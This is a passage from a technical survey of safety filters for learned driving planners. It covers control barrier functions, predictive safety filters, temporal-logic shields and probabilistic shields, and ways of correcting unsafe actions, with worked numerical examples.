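On a dry road, full braking stops the car in about 20 metres without a crash, although h dips to −0.8 metres on the way. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 40.5 metres to stop and hits the stopped car at 5 m/s, even though h was not negative when the stopped car appeared.

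So this h is not a control barrier function for a real car, because the definition requires a command that the car can execute. Ames and colleagues first prove that the headway function is valid for unlimited braking, and then derive barriers that respect the limits. If both cars can brake at up to b and react without delay, the gap has to be at least

- 1.8·v, if v < v_L + 1.8·b
- 1.8·v + (v − 1.8·b)²/(2·b) − v_L²/(2·b), otherwise

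where v is the ego vehicle's speed and v_L the leader's. With b = 8 m/s², the simple headway is enough as long as the ego vehicle is less than 14.4 m/s faster than the leader. Behind a stopped car at 18 m/s, it needs an extra 0.8 metres, exactly the dip calculated above. The correction matters much more with gentle braking. With the comfort limit of a quarter of gravity that Ames and colleagues use in their simulations, the gap grows from 32 to 70 metres. In those simulations, the plain headway barrier exceeded the comfort limits, whereas the corrected barriers started braking earlier and kept to both the headway and the limits.

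Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, drops the headway and uses Pek's braking distance, with equal brakes for both cars and no delay:

h = gap − v²/(2·b) + v_L²/(2·b)

In the worst case, the leader brakes at b and dh/dt = −v·(1 + a/b). At the boundary, the condition gives a = −b at every speed, so the filter commands full braking and never more. Leaving out the delay is optimistic, since a 0.3-second delay would add 5.4 metres to the required gap at 18 m/s.

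### Barriers for steering

The braking command appeared in the first derivative of h because h contained the speed. But the first derivative of the distance to the lane edge is the car's sideways speed, which steering does not change instantly, so steering appears only in the second derivative.

Higher-order barrier functions solve this in two stages. The first stage defines a new quantity from the distance h and its rate of change, and the second applies the barrier condition to that quantity:

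ψ = dh/dt + γ₁·h, with dψ/dt ≥ −γ₂·ψ

If γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 per second and a car is drifting towards the edge at 0.5 m/s, then at 1 metre from the edge it may keep drifting at that speed but no faster. At 0.5 metres, ψ has fallen to zero, and the car must accelerate away from the edge at 0.5 m/s² or more.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) restates the general theorem, under which a controller that satisfies the last condition keeps the car in the set where h and ψ are both non-negative. This set is smaller than the lane. A car 0.3 metres from the edge with the same drift is still in its lane but already outside the set.

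Nor does the two-stage method ensure that the required steering is physically possible. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues avoid both difficulties by including the sideways stopping distance in the barrier:

h = y_max − y − w²/(2·a_max)

Here y is the displacement from the lane centre, w is the sideways speed away from it, and a_max is the highest permitted sideways acceleration. Under their limit of 0.3 times gravity, a car drifting at 1 m/s needs 17 centimetres to stop drifting. They prove that the car can always stay within the lane without exceeding the limit. In a simulation of a curved road at 27.7 m/s, the car stayed within 0.9 metres of the centre.

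### Sampling time and conflicting constraints

The proofs assume that the filter updates the command continuously, but in practice a computer holds each command until the next step. Wang therefore caps γ at 1/Δt, where Δt is the step length, so that h cannot fall below zero within one step if its rate of change stays constant.

The rate does not stay quite constant, though. In the car-following example with a half-second step, the cap is γ = 2, and the filter allows an acceleration of 0.67 m/s². After half a second, h is −0.08 metres instead of zero because the ego vehicle has gained speed. If the leader also brakes at 8 m/s² during that half-second, h falls to −1.1 metres. A builder can shorten the step or add a margin for the largest possible error. Wang suggests using reachability analysis to get more exact bounds.

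A car in traffic also needs several barriers at once, and these can conflict. For example, the car ahead may require braking at 3 m/s² or more while a lorry close behind allows at most 1 m/s², so no command satisfies both constraints. RSS avoids this conflict by never requiring a car to make room for a vehicle behind it. Ames and colleagues leave the general problem of combining constraints, such as those for car following and lane keeping, to future work.

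Wang relaxes the constraints in a fixed order. The filter first stops protecting the safe distance to the vehicle behind and tries only to avoid touching it. It then allows more time to restore distances that another driver has violated. If a car cuts in and leaves h at −5 metres, the default setting requires the filter to restore the full distance within one step of 0.04 seconds, so h would have to grow at 125 metres per second. The relaxed program treats γ as a variable and keeps it as high as possible, so the car restores the distance over several steps. During that time there is no proof that the car is safe, only the legal-safety argument that the other driver broke the rules.

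### Tests on a learned highway planner

Wang applied these barriers to a reinforcement-learning planner that outputs an acceleration and a turn rate. The filter's constraints cover the vehicles ahead and behind, illegal merging, lane and road edges, the speed limit and tyre grip. The filter allows a move into the next lane only if the gaps in that lane are large enough.

The planner drove in 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds from recordings of German motorways, with 30% held back for testing, and also in a simulator whose traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. Wang trained one agent with the filter and one without:

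| Test | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no filter | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| Recorded traffic, with filter | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| Reactive traffic, no filter | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.01% |
| Reactive traffic, with filter | 0% | 0% | 68.78% |

The filter prevented every collision. In the recordings, the filtered agent also reached its goal more often than the unfiltered one, but in reactive traffic it reached the goal about 19 percentage points less often. Adding a training reward for needing fewer corrections recovered most of that loss. Each agent learned under different conditions, so the table does not isolate the filter's effect on an already trained planner. When Wang removed the filter from the agent trained with it, 29.27% of the recorded scenarios ended in a collision.

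The barrier theorem is proved, but the zeros in the table come from simulation. Wang ignores the reaction time and assumes that a car merging illegally behaves in one particular way. Wang acknowledges that this bound is not formally correct.

### A road-boundary filter on an undertrained policy

Road edges pose a separate difficulty. A barrier function has to be smooth, but maps store road edges as chains of straight segments, and the gradient of the distance to such a chain changes direction abruptly at the corners. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, use a modified distance that blends the directions of neighbouring segments. They cover the car with three circles and require each circle to stay inside both road edges, which gives six constraints.

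In May 2025, researchers tested the filter in simulation on a deliberately undertrained policy. The policy drove five 30-second runs on each of four road layouts, and the simulation put the car back on a road after every collision. Without the filter, the car hit a road edge an average of 28.6 times per run on a model of a laboratory test track, 26.2 times on a motorway interchange, 11.0 times at an urban intersection and 7.0 times at an invented intersection with winding lanes. With the filter, it never hit one. Each step took less than 25 milliseconds, fast enough for 40 updates a second.

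The policy crashed about once a second on the first road, so this is a demanding test of the planner's errors. It tests the car's physical limits only weakly, because the simulated vehicle was 16 centimetres long and could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², five times the braking limit in the earlier examples. Xu and colleagues note that the quadratic program may have no solution under tight control limits, as happened in the headway example.

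The tests also used a margin of approximately zero for errors between time steps, so the theorem about the condition does not strictly cover the filter tested. The simulation contained no other vehicles. Builders can use this work's practical way of representing road edges, but they would have to repeat the tests with realistic limits.

### When the barrier itself is learned

Finding a valid barrier function h by hand becomes difficult once tyre grip, steering limits and bends all matter, so several groups train a neural network to represent h. Training typically reduces violations of the barrier condition on sampled states, but does not guarantee that the condition holds between them.

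A learned barrier supports a guarantee only after a separate proof that no unsafe state has h ≥ 0 and that every state with h ≥ 0 has an executable command satisfying the rate condition. Both properties concern a single instant, so they should be easier to verify than 50 steps of driving. One method checks a dense grid of states and bounds how much the condition can change between grid points. With 100 values per variable, a grid over three variables has a million points, and a grid over eight has 10^16.

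Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained such a barrier at the Toyota Research Institute for a car with eight state variables. Simple barriers consider only the present moment, but a car on a straight can be far from the track edge and still be going too fast for the next bend. So their network estimates how close the car would come to the edge over the next few seconds under the best possible driving. They concentrated the training data on trajectories that only just stay on the track.

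On a closed course, the filter corrected a human driver on an oval with 12-metre-radius bends. It reduced the speed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the bends, changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians, and kept the car on the track. Each correction took about 3 milliseconds. Such tests on real cars are rare, but the learned safe set was only approximate. In simulation, after 30,000 rounds of training, a small network's failure rate was 66% with ordinary sampling and 30% with the new method, and longer training of the networks reduced it to 8%. Dallas and colleagues could not compute the exact safe set, so they used a larger network as the reference.

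A robot-arm experiment from November 2026 shows how a learned barrier can fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) plans in a latent space, a network's learned, compressed description of the arm's position. If a planned step lowers the learned barrier too far, a filter moves the step back along the barrier's gradient. In simulation, the arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of trials with one fixed obstacle. The best of 35 versions with an ordinary collision classifier scored 12 percentage points lower. The success rate was 83.8% with four possible obstacle positions, but dropped to 33.0% with random obstacles.

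Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to the training data. They trained the barrier on the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles, but the filter's corrections led the arm into states this planner rarely visited. The same could happen to a filter around a learned driving planner. Their barrier network has four hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, far more than the few hundred that Nath and colleagues gave as the practical limit of verification tools.

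Pan and colleagues come closer to a proof. They derive the barrier by hand and train a neural network during operation to predict how the real machine deviates from its model, for example in wind. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then estimates a bound on the network's error, and the filter allows for the largest error within that bound. Their theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability, provided that the machine's motion is sufficiently smooth.

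They tested the method in simulation and on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The conformal bound covers one new prediction at a time, so a 99% bound on each prediction does not give a 99% guarantee for a whole car trip. If the bound failed in 1% of cases and the car's filter made ten independent predictions a second, one would fall outside the bound every ten seconds on average, though most of these errors would be harmless.

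In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn a function of both the state and the command. The filter can then evaluate a command without a model of the car, much as the safety function φ(s, a) does. They prove that the car keeps to its constraints if the function is learned from an expert controller and the function's error stays below a known bound. They have no such proof for the version trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the method only in simulations of vehicle control.

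Developers could also try to train the barrier's behaviour into the planner. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes a network that uses camera images to imitate an expert controller whose barrier includes a safety margin. The proof treats the imitation error as a disturbance, so the guarantee weakens as the error grows. The other evidence comes from simulations of a pendulum and a car.

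### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does not need a barrier for the whole range of driving. It needs only a small terminal set of invariably safe states, such as standing still behind an obstacle, and a simple controller for them. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, search for a short sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that reaches this set:

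minimize ‖u₀ − u_p‖ subject to

- x₀ is the current state, and x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) at every step
- every state x_i and every command u_i stays within its limits
- the final state x_N lies in the terminal set

The car executes only u₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. If the planner's command leaves a safe path open, the solution has u₀ = u_p, so the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter returns the closest command that leaves one open.

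If a later search fails, the filter solves the problem with a shorter horizon, so that the path ends where the last successful one did. Once the car reaches the terminal set, the simple controller takes over. If the model is exact, the rest of the earlier path always solves this shorter problem, so the induction behind Pek's fail-safe manoeuvres also applies. Unlike Pek's layer, the filter finds both the corrected command and the escape path in one optimization.

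With the stopped car 37.4 metres ahead, the predictive filter intervenes later than the headway barrier. In this example, the terminal set is standstill at least 5 metres behind the stopped car, the time step is half a second, the horizon is three seconds, and the brakes can deliver 8 m/s². The ego vehicle drives at 18 m/s, and the planner proposes to hold that speed. The car would travel 9 metres in the next half-second and then need about 20 metres to stop. This is less than the available 32.4 metres, so the filter accepts the proposal. At the next step only 23.4 metres are left, and the filter changes the same proposal to braking at about 5 m/s². After that, the car has to brake fully. The headway barrier required 10 m/s² at the start, more than the brakes can deliver, although the car could still safely hold its speed for another half-second.

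The horizon has to be long enough for the car to reach the terminal set. From 30 m/s, full braking alone takes 3.75 seconds, so a filter with a three-second horizon would find no path to standstill. A longer horizon requires more computation and, as with Pek's manoeuvres, a longer traffic prediction. Swerving makes the optimization non-convex, so a solver may fail to find a path that exists and the filter may override the planner unnecessarily.

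Wabersich and Zeilinger also cover models learned from data. The filter then leaves a margin around the planned path that grows with each predicted step, and the proof holds with a chosen probability. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting. For a car, the limits on the state would have to exclude the areas that other road users could occupy, which change from moment to moment.

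A gust of wind or a slightly wrong friction value can still push the car into a state from which the optimization finds no path. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimization that can violate the state limits at a penalty, so it always has a solution. The smallest achievable penalty serves as a barrier function, which is zero wherever the original problem has a solution. They prove that the filter otherwise drives it back towards zero, returning the system towards states from which a safe path exists, and illustrate this with numerical examples. For a car, recovery may come too late, since the violated limit could be the distance to another vehicle.

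## Synthesising shields from temporal-logic rules

Distance rules and barrier functions keep the car inside a set of safe states. Many traffic rules instead concern the order of events, such as signalling before turning or waiting until the junction is clear. To build a shield for such rules, engineers write down the rules and a model of the traffic, and a program works out which actions are safe in each state.

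### Two driving rules in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes what happens over a sequence of time steps. Its basic elements are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the ego vehicle is in the junction". Besides the usual symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), it has four operators for time:

- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
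- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.

The rule that the ego vehicle is never in the junction together with another vehicle is

G ¬(ego ∧ other)

The rule that the indicator, once switched on, stays on for at least three steps is

G ((¬signal ∧ X signal) → (XX signal ∧ XXX signal))

Both are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. If the car breaks such a rule, it does so at a definite step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The car eventually arrives", or F arrived, is not a safety property. Even a car that has been parked for a year could still arrive, so no single action breaks the rule and the shield has nothing to block. This kind of shield therefore can't ensure that the car reaches its destination. Adding a deadline would turn arrival into a safety property, but the shield could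 enforce it only if the car had actions that met the deadline whatever the other traffic did, which it doesn't in a traffic jam.

### From the rules to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to compute a shield for a learning system:

1. A program translates each rule into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that remembers as much of the past as the rule requires. The junction rule needs one state, plus an error state for violations. The indicator rule needs four (off, on for one step, on for two, on for three or more), plus the error state.
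2. Engineers supply a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes in coarse terms how the car and the traffic can move. It may include movements that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do.
3. The program combines the automata into a game between the car and the traffic. In each round the traffic makes any move the abstraction allows, and then the car chooses an action. The car loses if a rule automaton reaches its error state.
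4. The program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the car can avoid losing forever. It starts with all states except the errors and removes any state in which some traffic move leaves the car without an action that leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
5. In each state of the winning region, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the car in the region.

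The earlier proof by induction also works with the winning region in place of the verified-safe states, so the guarantee again holds for a planner of any size. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the traffic could then force a violation while behaving as the abstraction allows.

The program can find consequences that the engineers never wrote down. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The resulting shield keeps the valve shut above 93 litres, a limit that is not in any of the rules. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

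If the traffic makes a move that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. This is logically correct, because the guarantee only covers traffic that fits the abstraction. But it would remove the protection just after something unexpected has happened on the road, so the system should detect this case and pass control to a fallback controller.

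### A junction game solved by hand

Suppose the road before a junction has three cells, with cell 1 next to the junction, and the car has two speeds. At each step the planner chooses one of these actions:

| Speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Stay in the cell | Move 1 cell, stay slow | Move 1 cell, become fast |
| Fast | Move 1 cell, become slow | Move 2 cells, stay fast | Not available |

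Before each choice, the sensors report whether the junction will be free or busy during the coming step. The report can change at every step. The car breaks the rule if it enters a busy junction. When the junction is free, a car that enters crosses it within the same step.

There are six combinations of cell and speed. A fast car in cell 1 has no safe action if the junction is busy, because even braking carries it one cell forward, so the program removes this state. In each of the other five states, the car can brake and end up in a state that is still on the list. Nothing else has to go, and these five states are the winning region. The shield is the following table:

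| State | Allowed if busy | Allowed if free |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, fast | Brake | Brake |
| Cell 3, slow | Brake, hold, accelerate | Brake, hold, accelerate |
| Cell 2, fast | Brake | Brake, hold |
| Cell 2, slow | Brake, hold | Brake, hold |
| Cell 1, slow | Brake | Brake, hold, accelerate |

A fast car in cell 3 has to brake even when the junction is free. If it held its speed, it would still be travelling fast when it reached cell 1, and the junction could be busy by then. The braking turns out to be unnecessary if the junction stays free.

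Longer-range sensors would avoid this. If "free" covered the next two steps, the car could hold its speed and drive through. The game's state would then have to include the previous report, which doubles the number of states to twelve. If the junction is always busy, the car waits forever without breaking the rule.

### Shields before and after the planner's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the planner chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the planner a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-posed shield replaces the planner's chosen action if it is unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls them pre-shields and post-shields. Both can use the same table. If the car is moving fast in cell 3, a preemptive shield offers only braking, while a post-posed shield brakes if the planner proposes holding its speed.

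A preemptive shield suits a planner that scores a short list of manoeuvres, because the shield can delete the forbidden ones, but not a finished network that outputs a steering angle. A post-posed shield requires no changes to the planner, though it still has to map the planner's output to an action in the game. The planner can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one, much as SanDRA does with its language model's three suggestions.

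In the one driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to circle a block without other traffic. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. This crude abstraction was enough because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, giving it a turning radius of about 23 pixels. This is an easy case because walls don't move.

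### Probabilistic shields

In real traffic, nearly every action carries some small risk, so a shield that tolerates none may block almost every action. Probabilistic shields therefore replace the game's adversarial traffic with traffic that moves at random with known probabilities, which makes the model a Markov decision process. For each action, a program computes the lowest probability of a violation that the car can still achieve after taking it.

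Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare this risk with that of the safest action available. Their shield allows an action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001%, the limit is 0.002%, and if it has a risk of 10%, the limit is 20%. The shield thus always leaves the car something to do, but it limits each decision separately and the risks add up.

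Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields do not guarantee an overall limit on risk. They also prove that any shield that enforces such a limit must interfere with at least one planner that already respects it.

Their counterexample is easy to adapt to driving. Suppose a car is equally likely to reach either of two junctions, and at each it can wait safely or squeeze through with a 2% risk of a collision. The overall limit is 1%. A planner that squeezes through at only one of the junctions has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit, while one that does so at both has a risk of 2%. The shield observes only the junction the car reaches, so it can't distinguish these planners. To enforce the limit, it has to forbid squeezing through at one or both junctions, which interferes with some planner that was within the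 limit.

Heck and colleagues' solution takes the car's history into account and allows more actions as it processes more recorded or live decisions, without exceeding the overall limit. In their experiments, it allowed significantly more actions than the alternatives with the same guarantee. Its main weakness is that it may need very many recorded decisions.

### A left turn with a limit of one collision in 10,000

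Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, applied a probabilistic shield to a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, with one other car and one pedestrian. Their formula, ¬collision U goal, means that the car reaches its goal without a collision, and the required probability is 0.9999. They divided the road into 2-metre cells and computed the highest probability of satisfying the formula for every state and each of four accelerations. The learned planner could choose only accelerations whose probability was above the threshold. If there were none, the car took the safest acceleration.

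They simulated 10,000 crossings with each planner. With both the car and the pedestrian present, the results were:

| Planner | Collisions | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Learned, with a penalty for collisions | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Learned, with the shield | 0% | 28.5 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0% | 87.3 |

In the last row, even a planner that picked at random from the actions the shield allowed had no collisions, so the safety came from the shield and the training only made the car faster. Raising the collision penalty was no substitute for the shield, because with the largest penalty the car learned to stay where it was.

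The tests do not confirm the figure of 0.9999, though. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) uses a formula in which K successful random runs give confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^K that the probability of success is at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.0001, 10,000 successful runs give only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000. The simulated road users also behaved as the shield's model assumed, so the tests are weak evidence of how the shield would perform around real drivers. *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments* (Haritz, Wanke and Liebig, 2024) objects that nobody has the full set of real-traffic probabilities this shielding method requires.

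Bouton and colleagues state that the finished planner meets the threshold, but their argument also has a gap. The shield applies the threshold separately at each step and assumes that the car will act as safely as possible from then on. A planner could therefore take on nearly the full 0.01% risk allowed at every step, and over the 28 steps of an average crossing the total risk could approach 0.3%.

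Even a true limit of 0.01% per crossing is weak over a long period. A car that makes 20 such turns a day makes 7,300 a year. If each carried the full permitted risk, the probability of at least one collision in a year would be 52%. Reducing that to 1% would require a limit of about 1.4 in a million per turn.

### Two hand-written layers for hidden traffic and motorways

Some researchers also use the term "shield" for layers that are not computed from a formula. Haritz and colleagues use it for a braking rule at junctions where buildings block the view. Their layer brakes at 7 m/s² when another road user has priority and the distance to the crossing point exceeds the car's stopping distance by less than a set margin. To account for hidden traffic, it assumes that a car is stationary at the edge of the concealed area and could pull out at full acceleration.

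They call this the worst case, but a hidden car that is already moving would arrive sooner. It is safer to assume that the car may be moving, as Orzechowski and colleagues do. The braking rule also has no effect once the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the crossing point, so it doesn't reduce the impact speed when a car appears too late to stop for.

The rule still worked well in simulation. On a collision measure that accounts for average speed, a driver based on time to collision scored 5.0, while the best learned planner with the layer scored 0.05 at a 17% lower average speed. A trivial driver that always accelerated to 50 km/h scored 0.13 with the layer, so the layer accounts for most of the improvement. Haritz and colleagues attribute their learned planners' remaining collisions to other vehicles but offer no proof.

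*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines traffic rules with reinforcement learning on motorways. A safety layer checks whether the distance to each of four surrounding vehicles is safe. A table lists which of four actions (faster, slower, keep speed or change lane) are allowed for each of the 16 combinations of results. If a network proposes a forbidden action, the layer switches to another network that was trained without that action. A separate automaton, the reward machine, rewards the planner for speed while the distances are safe. It resembles the rule automaton of a shield, but it affects only the reward and does not block actions.

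Yan and colleagues wrote this framework's table by hand and prove nothing about its safety. In particular, they do not show that an allowed action always leads to a state with another safe action. Some rows are questionable. For example, if the car is too close to the vehicles ahead and behind and can't change lanes, the table allows it only to keep its speed, so the layer forbids braking for the vehicle in front. RSS never restricts braking in this way.

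The tests had no collisions in ordinary multi-lane traffic, but the collision rate was 13.4% when neighbouring cars forced their way into the lane. The car's top speed was 10 m/s, which is slow for a motorway. The filter is still useful, since in a similar two-lane test 92.9% of runs were free of collisions with it, compared with 38.8% without it.

### Growth of the state space

A common objection to computed shields is that the game becomes too large. Bouton and colleagues' grid had 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. A joint model of all three has 204 × 793 × 145, or about 23 million states. A second car would raise the total to about 19 billion.

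Bouton and colleagues avoided modelling the car and pedestrian jointly by computing a separate shield for each, with about 190,000 states in total, and allowing only actions that both shields permitted. The table computed for the first car also works for a second, so more traffic adds little computation. Such local shields can conflict, however. The shield for the car might require the ego vehicle to clear the junction quickly while the one for the pedestrian requires it to stop. In that case, Bouton and colleagues have the vehicle brake hard, which they say is always safe in their scenario. It would not be safe everywhere, for example if the ego vehicle stopped across a lane of fast traffic.

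Jansen and colleagues reduce the model by leaving out everything that affects only the reward. An automated taxi has to keep track of which passengers it has picked up, but this doesn't affect collisions. With 20 pick-up points, leaving out this information makes the model about a million times smaller. In their own experiments on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

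Engineers can also compute the shield while the car is driving, as in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The program then needs to consider only situations that can develop from the present one, rather than every junction and arrangement of traffic, but it has to finish before the next decision. If it looks only a few seconds ahead, each path still has to end in an invariably safe state.

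### From cells to continuous roads

The other main objection is that cars don't move in cells. Suppose each cell in the junction game is 10 metres long and a slow car can cover up to 12 metres in one step. A car at the near edge of cell 2 could then enter the junction by holding its speed, although in the table that move ends in cell 1. To stay sound, the shield would have to forbid holding speed anywhere in cell 2 while the junction is busy, even for a car 19 metres away.

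Smaller cells would reduce this loss but make the game larger. Bouton and colleagues instead estimate the probability between grid points by interpolation and suggest a stricter threshold to cover the error. They do not calculate how large the error can be, so their figure of 0.9999 strictly applies only to the grid, not the road.

Reachable sets don't need cells, so Krasowski mostly uses them instead of games. Their disadvantage is that a fail-safe manoeuvre has to avoid every predicted movement of the traffic with one fixed trajectory, whereas in a game the car's later actions can depend on what the traffic does. A game with an equally good traffic model could therefore allow more actions.

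### Right of way and the rules of the sea

Krasowski's dissertation shows why a layer may need more than rules against collisions. In tests on recorded city traffic, a check on lane changes and car following helped the learned planner reach its goal more often. Adding a check for junctions prevented all collisions caused by the ego vehicle, but the vehicle reached its goal much less often. The junction check ignored right of way, so the vehicle usually waited until the junction was certain to be free. A more detailed rule, such as one that includes right of way, can therefore make a layer more permissive.

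Krasowski then turned to ships, which move slowly and have far fewer traffic rules. A ship may have to give way or hold its course, depending on whether the other ship is crossing, approaching head-on or overtaking. Krasowski wrote these duties in a temporal logic with time limits and tested the formulas on about 500 recorded encounters. Most ships complied, which suggests the formulas capture what sailors do.

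In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) built a safety layer on these rules. They combined the rules in a single diagram of operating modes and proved that the diagram represents the rules and their priorities correctly. At each decision, a search finds the manoeuvres that comply, and the learned planner chooses among them. If the other ship fails to give way and a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over. In simulation, the planner always obeyed the rules and never collided, while planners that learned the rules only through rewards often broke them and collided even after training.

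The guarantee covers compliance with the rules but not collision avoidance, since the emergency controller can only reduce the risk of a collision. It also assumes two ships with perfect knowledge of each other's position and speed. With three ships, the rules can conflict, for example by requiring a ship to hold its course for one and turn away for another. Krasowski and Althoff leave this problem to regulators, but a car meets several other road users at almost every junction.

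Krasowski considers it an open problem to guarantee, in a general and efficient way, that planners with continuous steering and acceleration outputs follow complex temporal rules in traffic. One difficulty is that compliance often depends on what other road users do next, so it matters how their motion is predicted, as it did in SanDRA's tests. Krasowski suggests combining reachable sets with the discrete methods behind shields, and SanDRA's check already does something similar.

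## Correcting an unsafe plan by replacement, projection or masking

When the checker rejects a plan, the safety layer has to give the car another action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods, which the earlier examples illustrate. The van used a stored braking manoeuvre (replacement), the barrier-function filter selected the permitted command closest to the planner's (projection), and the preemptive shield removed forbidden actions before the planner chose (masking). All three give the same guarantee, but they differ in how much of the planner's intended behaviour they preserve and in what the layer has to compute.

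### The three rules

As before, φ(s, a) equals 1 if the checker has verified action a in state s, and A_φ(s) is the set of all actions verified in s.

Replacement executes the planner's action if φ(s, a) = 1 and otherwise executes ψ(s), where ψ is any function that always returns a verified-safe action. ψ can draw a random action from the set of verified-safe actions A_φ(s) or call the fallback controller. The fallback needs only one safe action, so it still works when there is no time to compute the whole set.

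Projection executes the verified-safe action closest to the planner's:

ã = the action â in A_φ(s) that minimizes dist(a, â)

Masking acts before the choice. Suppose the planner picks action a with probability π(a | s) from a list. The mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to one:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a)·π(a | s) / (sum of π(a′ | s) over all a′ in A_φ(s))

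### One lane change under each rule

Suppose the ego vehicle is overtaking a lorry on a motorway and wants to return to the right-hand lane. The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the lorry at 20 m/s, which is the lorry's speed limit. The ego vehicle's rear bumper is 2 metres ahead of the lorry, and the checker requires a gap of 12 metres before the ego vehicle may enter the lane. The planner proposes to enter after 1 second, when the gap will be 7 metres. If both vehicles hold their speed, any entry time from 2 seconds up to the planner's limit of 5 seconds would be safe.

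To illustrate masking, suppose the planner chooses from three options: enter after 1 second (probability 60%), enter after 3 seconds (25%), or stay in the left-hand lane (15%).

| Rule | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | Brakes in the left-hand lane |
| Replacement by a random safe action | Enters after 2 to 5 seconds, 3.5 on average |
| Projection | Enters after 2 seconds |
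| Masking | Enters after 3 seconds (62.5%) or stays in its lane (37.5%) |

The fallback is the most disruptive. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² slows the car to 21 m/s and leaves a gap of 3.5 metres to the lorry. If the car then holds that speed, the gap grows by only 1 metre per second and takes another 8.5 seconds to reach 12 metres.

Projection stays closest to the plan but leaves no margin, since the car enters with a gap of exactly 12 metres. Krasowski and colleagues found this to be a problem in their experiments, because an action on the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions in the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there may be hardly any left, and small rounding errors can then leave the optimization without a solution. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the set. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2019), whose work they survey,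 go further and argue for the action that leads farthest from danger, because a real machine never quite matches its model.

How well masking works depends on which actions are on the list, and here the list did not include entering after 2 seconds. In Wang's highway work, a masked planner with only three actions reached its goal less often than a planner that used projection. Krasowski and colleagues suspect that the small number of actions was the reason.

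### What "nearest" means for a trajectory

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and the obvious one, comparing positions at equal times, can give odd results. Suppose a planner proposes driving straight on at 20 m/s and the checker rejects this. One safe alternative follows the same path half a second later, and another shifts the whole trajectory 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane. The delayed trajectory is 10 metres from the original at every point and the shifted one only 3.5, so the layer would change lanes rather than delay by half a second. It would choose the delay only if it weighted squared sideways errors more than eight times as heavily as squared errors along the road.

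Measuring the distance between commands raises a similar problem, because steering is an angle and acceleration is in m/s². A builder can rescale both to run from −1 to 1, but the scaling also sets how much steering counts as equal to a given amount of braking. If manoeuvres are chosen from a list, there may be no sensible distance between them. For instance, it is unclear whether braking or moving left is closer to "keep going".

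### When passing left and passing right are both safe

Suppose a crate 1 metre wide lies in the middle of a wide one-way street. The ego vehicle is 2 metres wide and must leave 0.3 metres of clearance, so its centre has to pass at least 1.8 metres to the left or right of the crate's centre. The street has room for offsets of up to 3 metres in either direction. The safe offsets therefore form two separate ranges, from −3 to −1.8 metres and from 1.8 to 3 metres.

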